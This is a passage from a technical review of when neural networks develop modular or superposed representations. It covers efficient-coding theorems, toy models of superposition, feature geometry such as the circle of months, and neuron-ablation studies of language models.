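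where the sum runs over every neuron j and every pair of different variables k and l. The first term is constant. The second is zero only if no neuron has weights on two variables, so the cheapest code is modular. For example, a neuron that computes 0.8 times one variable minus 0.6 times another needs a bias of 1.4a, and 1.4² is 1.96. Two separate neurons with the same weights would pay 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

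This proof uses independence mainly to guarantee that the variables sometimes reach their extremes together. The later theorem assumes this directly instead of independence, so it can also apply to correlated data, which includes nearly all real data.

Whittington and colleagues have since corrected their paper, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof of a theorem about networks that receive only combinations of the variables. The theorem is false without the assumption that activations are linear functions of the variables, which the original version did not include. The counterexample uses two independent variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. It divides their sum and their difference by √2 and gives each result a pair of neurons, one active when the result is positive and the other when it is negative. No neuron needs a bias, and the total energy is 2/3, compared with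 4/3 for the best linear code, but every neuron responds to both variables.

Splitting the original variables in the same way, without taking sums and differences, also gives an energy of 2/3. So for these data, once neurons can divide a quantity into positive and negative halves, separate neurons no longer use less energy than mixed ones. The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues still holds, but it too covers only linear codes, a restriction it states explicitly.

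This problem may be smaller for properties that are usually absent. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, worked out when it is cheapest to split a single variable I into two halves. For a variable that is never negative, splitting stops paying when

P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩.

For a property that is either present or absent, this means it must be absent more than half the time. Most properties of text easily meet that condition. But the result covers only one variable at a time, so it does not prove that a nonlinear network would keep several such properties in separate neurons.

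### Tests on trained networks

The theorem covers only linear networks, so the evidence for nonlinear ones has to come from experiments. Dorrell and colleagues ran several and scored each network by how much its neurons specialise. For each neuron, they estimated how much its activation reveals about each variable when the others are already known, then calculated the share belonging to the variable it reveals most about. Conditioning on the other variables matters because a neuron that encodes only "what" would otherwise seem to encode some information about "where" whenever the two are correlated.

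The what-and-where network had 25 hidden neurons. Its training penalised squared activations and squared weights, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds. When trained on all 81 images, the network used separate groups of neurons for "what" and "where", provided that the penalties were applied and activations could not be negative.

The researchers then made the two variables dependent by removing images from one corner of the range, removing images along the diagonal starting from the middle, or duplicating images on the diagonal. Removing corners reduced modularity much more than the other changes did at the same level of dependence. Deleting a single corner image did not mix the neurons, but deleting more of the corner did. The linear theory would predict that one missing image is not enough, because one missing point cuts much less off a nine-by-nine grid than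 off a three-by-three one. For w = (−1, −1), the two sides of the inequality are about 50.0 and 31.2, so separate neurons are still favored.

Two other experiments gave the same pattern. In one, a nonlinear autoencoder had to reproduce three variables with 21 possible values each. In the other, a larger network had to reproduce 12,288 computer-generated images that varied in six ways. Instead of the same biological constraints, the image network had strong weight penalties and hidden units limited to ten values each, which the researchers regard as a rough equivalent. Its result therefore makes the finding more general but is a less direct test of the theory.

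The clearest evidence that range can matter more than proportion comes from a recurrent network that moves around a small room. It is given the reward's location at the start, then receives only its own movements, which it must use to track its position and the direction and distance to the reward. Dorrell and colleagues put the reward in a random place in some rooms and in one of two fixed places in the rest, and varied the share of each. Separate neurons encoded position and reward even when only a minority of rooms had randomly placed rewards, presumably because those rooms supplied combinations of position and reward location that the others lacked. Neurons that mixed the two appeared only when every room used the fixed places.

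A rare combination of values helps separate the variables only if errors are penalized enough for the network to learn it. The theory, though, assumes perfect reconstruction, so even a point that appears once in a million examples counts as part of the range. Dorrell and colleagues tested this with four points at the corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 1%. When errors were penalized heavily, the network reproduced all four points and each variable had its own neurons. When the penalty was lower, the network failed to reproduce the rare corner and mixed the variables.

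### When the inputs overlap

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes that each variable changes the input in its own direction, at right angles to the others. *Convex Efficient Coding* removes this assumption by giving the network the input x = As, where each column of the matrix A is the direction in which one variable moves the input. If two columns point in similar directions, the penalty on weights favours similar directions for those variables in the hidden layer too.

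The geometric test stays the same, but with a different matrix:

F = λD(AᵀA)D − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the variables, and D is a diagonal matrix that depends on their variances, their minimums, λ and A. The network gives each variable its own neurons if and only if the convex hull of the data encloses the new ellipse and touches it only along the axes. Earlier results for similar problems did not give conditions that were both necessary and sufficient. If the columns of A are orthonormal, λ cancels out and F is the same as before.

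On the grid, suppose the two columns have length 1 and an inner product of ρ, and λ is 1. With all nine points present, the formula gives separate neurons only if ρ is between about −0.26 and 0.26, so enough overlap mixes the variables even though their range is complete. With the corner (−1, −1) missing, the variables mix when the columns are at right angles (ρ = 0), but a ρ of −0.1 restores separate neurons. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing both which combinations a dataset contains and how the input represents them.

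### Context-dependent tasks and the dimension of the input

In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) used a different kind of experiment and also found that the form of the input determines whether a network uses separate neurons for separate contexts. For example, a shopper may want a ripe banana to eat now but an unripe one to eat later in the week, so the same fruit requires different decisions in the two contexts.

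The stimuli had three binary variables that mattered for decisions, four irrelevant ones, and two inputs that showed which of two contexts applied. A network with one hidden layer learned between one and 20 tasks at the same time. Each task was a yes-or-no classification with a randomly chosen rule for each context. A linear classifier could do a task from the original variables within one context, but usually no single linear classifier could do it in both. The hidden layer had to create suitable combinations of the variables unless the input already contained them.

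Johnston and Fusi varied the input between two extremes. At the low-dimensional extreme, each variable had its own dimension. At the high-dimensional extreme, each dimension represented one combination of values across all the variables. They counted the hidden neurons that were active in only one context, and separately measured whether the contexts used different subspaces.

| Input | Few tasks | Many tasks |
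|---|---|---|
| Low-dimensional | Separate neurons | Separate neurons |
| High-dimensional | No modular structure | Separate subspaces |

Networks with low-dimensional inputs developed separate groups of neurons with either one task or ten. Networks with fully high-dimensional inputs did not develop such groups in either case, although they did develop separate subspaces with enough tasks. Between these extremes, the separate groups disappeared once the mixing in the input passed a critical amount. In a revised version, *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi extend the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex tasks more generally, and still find separate groups of neurons only when the input is low-dimensional.

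The number of tasks matters because there are several ways to divide a context-dependent problem into easier parts. For a single task, dividing the stimuli by another variable, such as size, may work as well as dividing them by context. Each additional task rules out some of these alternatives, but dividing by context always works because every task is linear within a context.

The input affects modularity through learning speed. Johnston and Fusi split each input into its low-dimensional and high-dimensional components and trained separate networks on each. Separate neurons began to disappear at about the point where networks began to learn faster from the high-dimensional component. Adding variables that are irrelevant to the answer slows learning from that component because there are more combinations to learn. As expected, networks with four irrelevant variables kept their separate neurons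 at higher levels of input mixing than networks with none.

The what-and-where network developed separate neurons even though its input was as high-dimensional as it could be, with each pixel standing for one combination of "what" and "where". This seems to conflict with Johnston and Fusi's result, but the experiments differ in several ways. The what-and-where network had to output the variables, and its training penalized activity. Johnston and Fusi's networks classified stimuli, and they developed separate neurons for different contexts, not for different variables. Neither experiment shows which difference matters. A low-dimensional input is therefore probably not a general requirement for modularity, even if it was one in Johnston and Fusi's setting.

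### How far the assumptions hold for a transformer

In this theory, individual neurons are special because their activations cannot be negative. Otherwise, the network could rotate its code, mixing every neuron, with no added penalty. The recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues fit the theory, since ablating neurons separated the tasks only when activations could not be negative. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) similarly found, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, that clusters of neurons carried out particular computations when activations had to be positive. Transformers meet this condition only partly. GPT-2's neurons can go slightly below zero, to about −0.17. Many newer models use gated neurons, whose output is a product of two terms and can be strongly negative.

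The energy cost is a bigger problem. Developers of language models commonly use weight decay, which penalises large weights, but they do not normally penalise activations. In the theory, the cost of activity determines whether neurons are separate or mixed. For inputs at right angles, the cost of weights alone is lowest when the variables use perpendicular directions in activation space, which is true of separate neurons and of any rotation of them. Weight decay alone therefore gives us reason to expect separate subspaces, but no reason to expect separate neurons. Consistent with this, Whittington and colleagues found that removing any one of the constraints produced mixed neurons in small linear networks with six variables.

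The assumption of linearity also fails for transformers, because their blocks of neurons are nonlinear, though this may matter less in some layers than in others. Whittington and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on cubed inputs. The early layers, which had to undo the cubing, were mixed, and the later layers were modular. If transformers behaved similarly, the theory would fit best in layers where the relevant variables are already easy to read off, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

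The theory also assumes a known list of variables. No one has such a list for web text, which may also contain more features than the network has neurons, a case the theorem excludes. An incomplete list can also make separate neurons look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated but occurred in every combination, and each neuron ended up encoding the position of one object. When the researchers analysed the network as if they knew of only two objects, the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both of the others. In a language model, some neurons that look mixed could each respond to a single property that researchers haven't thought of.

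Finally, the theorem describes the most efficient possible network, which training may not find. The network that training produces can depend on how much the hidden layers change during training. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of learning the same context-dependent task. The hidden layers developed structure that reflected the task in "rich" learning, where they change substantially, but not in "lazy" learning, where they stay close to their random starting point. Language models also never predict their text perfectly, so the result for rare corners probably applies to them too. A combination that appears only a few times in trillions of tokens may have the same effect on the neurons as one that never appears.

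## How sparsity and correlation decide which features share directions

When a layer has to represent more features than it has neurons, a case that the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues excludes, some features must share neurons. This is called superposition. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with (not be at right angles to) that of at least one other feature, and a decoder must be able to recover every feature from the activations to within a chosen error.

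The mixed what-and-where network doesn't meet the first condition because its two feature directions are at right angles, so mixed neurons are not proof of superposition. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that neurons can become mixed even in a layer with spare capacity, because random starting weights may assign several features to the same neuron.

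Superposition is also different from a lack of modularity, and either can occur without the other. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores four features. "Finnish" and "Korean" point in opposite directions along the first dimension, and "chess" and "Python" do the same along the second. Each feature shares its dimension with another, but the functions that identify the language and the subject are fully separable, since zeroing the first dimension disables only the language function. Conversely, functions can be inseparable without superposition. If the region neuron of the what-and-where network also supplies an output for "top row", ablating it damages both outputs, although no feature directions overlap.

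### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the first clear demonstration that training can produce superposition. Their network receives a list x of d features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes the features sparse. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than d, and then tries to reconstruct it:

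x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, in which the researchers can weight some features more than others.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same when the features are usually present. As the features become rarer, the ReLU network begins to store extra ones, at first by pointing pairs of features in opposite directions.

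Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). With W = (1, −1), the hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the model reconstructs the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
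| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network's output is wrong only in the last row, where both features are active. This case occurs with probability p², and the network gets both features wrong, so the average squared error is 2p². If the network instead stored the first feature perfectly and always output zero for the second, the error would be p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. With p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it.

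The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the ReLU decoder explains 99% of it when p is 0.01. A poor score from a linear classifier is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent from the activations.

Rarity encourages features to share directions in the toy model. That model has too few dimensions, so it must either share them or drop features, and sharing does less harm when features are rare. Rarity has the opposite effect in the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, where two properties that never occur together get separate neurons if both are rare enough. Their network has spare neurons and is penalized for activity, so it shares neurons only when sharing saves energy. Predicting the effect of sparse data therefore requires knowing how many features the layer must represent relative to its size.

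Elhage and colleagues found regular arrangements when all the features were independent, equally rare and equally important. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, many features formed opposite pairs, with each feature using half a dimension. Others formed triangles (two thirds of a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (three quarters) or pentagons (two fifths). These groups often lay at right angles to one another, so features interfered only within their own group. When the researchers made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it, giving it more room. When they made that feature rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network dropped the rare feature.

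The hidden layer in these experiments has no activation function, so its axes are arbitrary and it has no neurons in the usual sense. In another version, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained the network on ten features with five neurons. As the features became sparser, neurons went from representing one feature each to representing several. They consider this version a weak model of real neurons, because the extra ReLU doesn't help the network and training produces solutions that bypass it wherever possible.

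### When interference helps

Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features. The network generally put them at right angles if it had room, placed them close together if it had less, and merged them into one direction representing their sum if it had less still. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. But the paper mostly treats overlap as a drawback of storing more features.

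Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can also be useful. They split the reconstruction of each feature into a signal, which comes from the feature itself, and interference, which comes from all the others:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩xⱼ + bᵢ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. If the features are rare and uncorrelated, the interference is noise. ‖wᵢ‖² must then be close to 1 for the signal to arrive at full strength, and the ReLU and a negative bias remove the noise.

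Suppose two features always have the same value, and the network stores both in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. The reconstruction of the first feature is then half its own value (the signal) plus half the second feature's value (the interference). Because the two values are equal, the reconstruction is exact without any filtering.

The same thing happens with larger groups if the data are low-rank, meaning the features vary together in only a few independent ways. If the data vary in at most m ways, the best linear solution makes WᵀW a projection onto those m directions, and the interference equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ, the part of the feature that the signal leaves out. For example, if twelve features follow a perfect circular pattern and the network has two dimensions, each ‖wᵢ‖² is 1/6, so each feature supplies a sixth of its own reconstruction and the other eleven supply the rest.

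This solution also needs smaller weights. Filtering requires ‖wᵢ‖² ≈ 1 for every feature, so its squared weights sum to about d. A projection onto m dimensions has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its trace, which is the sum of the squared weights, is m. Weight decay penalises this sum and therefore favours the low-rank solution when m is much smaller than d. Because real data are only approximately low-rank, this solution leaves errors. A network can combine the two methods by using correlations for most of the reconstruction and a ReLU to remove false positives.

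Prieto and colleagues first tested this on twelve artificial features, arranged like the months of the year so that neighbours often occurred together. They kept the training data fixed and varied the number of hidden dimensions.

- With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle, as a linear network would.
- With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, matching features that rarely occurred together, and used the ReLU to filter the interference.
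- With twelve dimensions, it gave every feature its own direction and the circle disappeared.

Even in this simple setting, the geometry depends on the size of the layer as well as the data. The correlations determined which features were neighbours or opposites, and the layer size determined whether the network used a circle, pairs or neither.

### Months, Christmas and the Beatles

The researchers then used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each training example was a list of ones and zeros recording which of these words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, regardless of their order or how often they appeared. An autoencoder had to compress this list and reconstruct it. This design is useful because each feature is a word, so the true features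 are known.

With 200 hidden dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as sports, names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight norms. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder could recover the months with an R² of 0.98, even though none of their directions were at right angles to each other.

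Interference affects how well the network reconstructs individual words. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, related words such as the surnames of the band members supplied much of the missing signal, and context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles". The network reconstructed "Christmas" on its own as only 0.2, where the correct value is 1, and relied on words such as "December" for the rest. When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out.

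Frequency affected which method the network used. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard. Another 4,073 words required a nonlinear decoder, and the rest presumably met neither standard. This test cannot distinguish frequent words that benefit from interference from those that have a direction almost to themselves. But the researchers also measured the overlap within two groups of words as the layer grew. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals from one to ten still overlapped in an ordered arrangement.

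Words formed meaningful clusters even when the network represented them poorly, with an R² below 0.3. With 200 dimensions, many scientific words were only partly recoverable, but medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology already occupied different parts of the science cluster. The network seems to learn which words belong together before it can reliably tell them apart.

### Other sources of the same shapes

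A circle can also form without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, where totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each pair of numbers appeared only once, so no number predicted another. The network still arranged the numbers in circles, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy was still 94% when the researchers kept only the directions for these sines and cosines and replaced the rest, more than 90% of the dimensions, with their averages. Accuracy fell to 3% when they removed those directions instead.

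The circle of months in a language model could therefore come from the text, from the usefulness of circles for questions such as "what is five months after November?", or from both. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the text is a source in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They found that, after allowing for the frequency of each month, how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the number of months between them. They proved that word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from such co-occurrences, must then vary as sine and cosine waves, and that the two largest waves form a circle. The predicted shapes matched those in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of language models.

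Karkada and colleagues also removed every sentence that contained two months, and the circle survived in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, which still give each month a distinctive set of words that appear near it. The arrangement of twelve words can therefore depend on the statistics of a large part of the vocabulary. Changing it by filtering the training data would require removing much more than the sentences that mention two months.

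Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the proof to other kinds of symmetry. Their predictions for the months had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with embeddings based on 17 million words of Wikipedia, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months. They also predicted the arrangement of musical chords in Bach's chorales and found the expected pattern for stars and other celestial objects in five of seven language models. For language models, they matched shapes in trained models without changing the training text, and they suggest only that the same rule may apply.

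### Agreement between independently trained networks

If correlations restrict how a network can arrange its features, networks trained from different random seeds should arrange them more similarly when the correlations are stronger. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) tested this with small classifiers. Each input contained evidence for several classes. The network had to compress the input into a third as many dimensions as there were classes, then name the class with the most evidence.

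The researchers used three kinds of data. In the first, the pieces of evidence were independent. In the second, each piece always appeared with a partner from another class. In the third, the classes formed a ring and neighbouring classes often appeared together, which is a global correlation because it connects every class to the others. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks, giving 45 pairs to compare. They calculated the cosine similarity between every two class directions within each network. They then scored each pair of networks by the correlation between their similarity values. Rotating a network's hidden layer does not affect this score.

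| Data | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

When features are uncorrelated, almost any arrangement of their directions works equally well, and which one a network learns depends on chance. Correlations within pairs of features restrict the angle between the two features in each pair but little else, while global correlations restrict the whole arrangement.

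In autoencoders, Prieto and colleagues found that features that occur together can overlap and support each other, but in a classifier, Stevinson and colleagues found that such features were arranged to avoid interference. The classifier has to identify which of the classes present has the most evidence, so overlap between them would probably cause mistakes. Correlations can lead networks to the same geometry, but the task helps determine which geometry they reach.

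Image classifiers gave a similar result, except in a test with a pretrained model. Transformers trained from scratch on four image datasets had agreement scores between 0.80 and 0.99 across seeds, and placed similar classes, such as cats and dogs, close together. Stevinson and colleagues then repeated the experiment on one of the datasets with a model that had already trained on more than 14 million other images. This time the order of the classes varied randomly between seeds, and the classes were about equally far apart. They attribute this to the pretrained model making almost no mistakes, so that no pair of classes was harder to distinguish than another. If so, the arrangement depends on which classes the network has trouble telling apart at that layer, and earlier training can change that.

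These results make random seeds harder to use as a baseline for the effects of data composition, because how much seeds differ depends on how correlated the data are. A baseline from uncorrelated synthetic data could greatly overstate how much models trained on web text vary between seeds. Two networks can also show low agreement while representing the same things. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis in which networks with exactly the same features, arranged differently, can look less similar than networks that share only some features.

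### From word lists to web text

Web text has sparse features, strong correlations and very uneven frequencies, so a language model trained on it probably uses several of these arrangements at once. The toy models suggest that very frequent features will have directions nearly to themselves, while rarer ones will overlap with related features and depend on context. Families of words with a strong common pattern, such as the months, should be arranged similarly in separately trained models. We have less reason to expect this of features that are only weakly correlated with others.

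If the direction for "Beatles" overlaps with those for the band members' names, removing it will also weaken those names but should have little effect on words about chemistry. Separating two subjects could therefore be much easier than separating two facts within a subject. The proportions of the training data should matter too, since the pentagon experiment suggests that repeating code, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, would give its features more room. These are predictions from small networks, and a large model might have enough dimensions to keep many related features apart, as the autoencoder eventually did with the months.

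The toy autoencoders leave out most of what a language model does. They only have to reproduce their input, whereas a language model has to compute new features from old ones. Shi and colleagues review proofs that, for some families of tasks, computing features takes far more dimensions than storing the results. A language model can also discard anything that doesn't help it predict the next token. The bag-of-words experiments start from a known list of features, but for a language model, researchers have to estimate the features, often with sparse autoencoders, whose results depend on their training data.

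The autoencoders also can't show whether different functions use different neurons, because the axes of their hidden layers are arbitrary. They can't settle the dispute over whether researchers can understand a language model's neurons without training a second network. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a small transformer trained on the same Wikipedia text. But they trained it to report which words had already appeared, a task close to the autoencoder's, so the result is only weak evidence about transformers that predict the next word.

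## Whether language models divide as their training text divides

Nobody has a full list of a language model's features, so researchers usually test its modularity on broad domains, such as languages, school subjects or kinds of reasoning. Two 2026 studies that did this reached different conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues found separate neurons for languages and code but not for exam subjects, and concluded that neurons separate "where and only where training data was modular at the token level". *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by a group at MIT, found largely separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning, although most of the tasks were in ordinary English.

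### The argument from tokens

The rule that Armstrong and colleagues propose has three premises:

1. Some domains, such as Chinese and English, use largely different tokens. Others, such as biology and physics, use mostly the same ones.
2. Text with different tokens produces gradients on different neurons, while text with similar tokens produces gradients on the same neurons.
3. Over billions of tokens, these updates make neurons specialise in the domain that trains them.

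If all three hold, a model should divide where its training tokens divide.

The premise about gradients needs evidence, because it doesn't follow from the tokens being different. Different tokens enter the network through different weights, much as different pixels did in the what-and-where network. But neurons in later layers process all tokens, and any neuron active on a sentence can receive a gradient from it. Chinese and English could therefore train the same neurons wherever the two languages require the same computation. The premises also don't justify the word "only", since neurons might separate for reasons unrelated to tokens.

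Armstrong and colleagues tested only the predicted division, in finished models.

### Languages and exam subjects

The models were Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral (7 billion), which together have 939,008 neurons. In one test, the domains were four groups of exam questions: quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. In the other, the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and code.

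For each neuron n and domain d, Armstrong and colleagues averaged the absolute activation over all the tokens in the domain's text. They called this M(d, n) and turned it into a share:

share(d, n) = M(d, n) / Σ M(d′, n),

where the sum runs over the four domains. A neuron that is equally active in all four has a share of 25% in each. To reach 60% in one domain, it must be 4.5 times as active there as it is on average in the other three.

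The researchers then disabled the 2% of neurons with the highest share for a domain by setting their activations to zero. They excluded the 0.1% of neurons that were most active overall, because disabling those harms every domain. They measured the damage to each of the four domains and subtracted the damage from disabling an equal number of random neurons. If the domains have separate neurons, only the diagonal of the resulting four-by-four matrix should be large.

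| | Exam subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a share above 60% | None | 0.65% to 1.14% |
| Mean damage to the target domain | 12.1 to 18.1 points of accuracy | 1.82 to 3.37 nats |
| Mean damage to other domains | 3.1 to 7.6 points of accuracy | −0.060 to 0.006 nats |
| Largest overlap between two neuron sets | 1.6% | 0.3% |

An increase in loss of 3.37 nats means that the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell by a factor of about 29. The largest effect was in Mistral 7B, where disabling the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats and the loss on English by only 0.013. These results are clear double dissociations. A simple classifier could identify the exam subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, but no neuron came close to being specific to one subject.

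The overlap figures add little to this. Two random sets that each contain 2% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 1%. Nearly all the subject pairs were well below that, as the language pairs were, even though the paper reports no modularity for subjects. The measure almost guarantees low overlap because a neuron's four shares must add up to 100%, so a high share in one domain leaves little for the others.

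The 60% threshold is also a poor guide to which neurons matter. The four sets of language and code neurons together make up about 8% of each model, but at most 1.14% of neurons passed the threshold. So at least 85% of the neurons that the researchers disabled did not pass it, yet disabling them produced the dissociation.

Exam subjects also look more separable than the paper claims. Armstrong and colleagues describe the subject matrices as flat and report that damage to the target subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage to other subjects. Their own ranges contradict this, because in the model with the least damage to other subjects (3.1 points), the target lost at least 12.1 points, 3.9 times as much. Some of the matrices may still be irregular, since disabling the elementary-science neurons harmed every subject, but the averages suggest partial separation.

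### Code neurons and mathematics

Armstrong and colleagues also tested whether the neurons for each language or for code help solve school mathematics problems. The problems are in English, so if a model divided strictly by the language of the text, disabling the English neurons should reduce performance the most. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
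|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Disabling the code neurons did the most harm in all three models. With only 150 problems, the difference between two scores is uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, but in every model the score was lower by more than that when code neurons were disabled instead of random ones. In Qwen, disabling random neurons happened to raise the score. The researchers call the Qwen comparison conservative for this reason, but the higher baseline makes the damage look larger, at 17.3 points instead of the 12.0 lost relative to the intact model.

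The small sample is a bigger problem for their claim about Chinese. Disabling Chinese neurons lowered Llama's score by 10 points and Qwen's by 1.3 points, and did not lower Mistral's. Llama's drop may be partly chance. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the order to how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data, but they only presume those amounts. The presumption is also odd, because Qwen's developer is a Chinese company and one would expect Qwen's data to contain the most.

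An earlier experiment found much less connection between code and mathematics. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, removed neurons from another version of Mistral 7B if they were much more active on code than on general text. They stopped when the model's accuracy at predicting code had fallen by about a fifth. Its scores on elementary and high-school mathematics stayed at 94% of their original level, and its score on abstract algebra rose to 118%, which is probably noise. Its score on formal logic fell to 80%. These exams were multiple choice, while the problems Armstrong and colleagues used require a worked solution. Code neurons may matter more for writing out a calculation than for choosing an answer, or the earlier experiment may have damaged the model less.

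The MIT study supports some connection, since it found that mathematics and code tasks share many more neurons than, for example, mathematics and physical reasoning tasks do. None of these studies shows what the shared neurons do. They might carry out step-by-step procedures common to programs and calculations, or they might just process digits and operators, which are frequent in both code and arithmetic but rarer in the English, Spanish and Chinese text that Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison.

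### Separate neurons for kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* covers six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and 46 tasks in four domains. The researchers chose these domains because each depends on a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short program will print. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition.

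The neurons with the highest attribution scores overlapped about four times as much between tasks in the same domain as between tasks in different domains. To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers disabled the top 0.1% for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average if the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points if they were not.

These losses depend heavily on the ablation method. In the main experiment, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its value on a paired prompt that has a different correct answer, which pushes the model towards a particular mistake. In Qwen2.5 32B, they also tried setting activations to zero, as Armstrong and colleagues did. The table gives the average accuracy loss in points.

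| Domain of the disabled neurons | Replaced: same domain | Replaced: other domains | Zero: same domain | Zero: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The pattern remains, but the losses are much smaller. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Across all six models, disabling social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant.

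The choice of cutoff also matters. Overlap within domains was 5.4 times the overlap across domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%. The most important neurons are therefore much more specific to a domain than the many that contribute less.

The researchers used GPT-2 to check whether the prompts alone could produce this structure. GPT-2 answered both prompts of a pair correctly 77% of the time on language tasks but only 3% to 9% of the time on reasoning tasks, where chance is 25%. It tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, but only 1.6 times as high without the language tasks. The researchers conclude that a model develops separate neurons for a kind of reasoning only if it can do that reasoning.

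This control may instead have missed structure in GPT-2, because if the model barely responds to the difference between two prompts, its attribution scores for those tasks may be mostly noise. GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in both size and training data, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

The control for meaning is more convincing. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap recovered the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best. Tasks in the same domain also overlapped more after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. But this effect was 0.14 standard deviations with the best of their four similarity measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, and 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Similar meanings therefore probably account for some of the overlap.

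Similar formats could account for more of it. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* that format has a large effect on which neurons matter. They studied models that send each token to only a few of many groups of neurons. Samples with the same content and format shared 61% to 67% of their most important neurons, while samples with the same content in different formats (free generation and multiple choice) shared 35%.

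### Interference as an explanation

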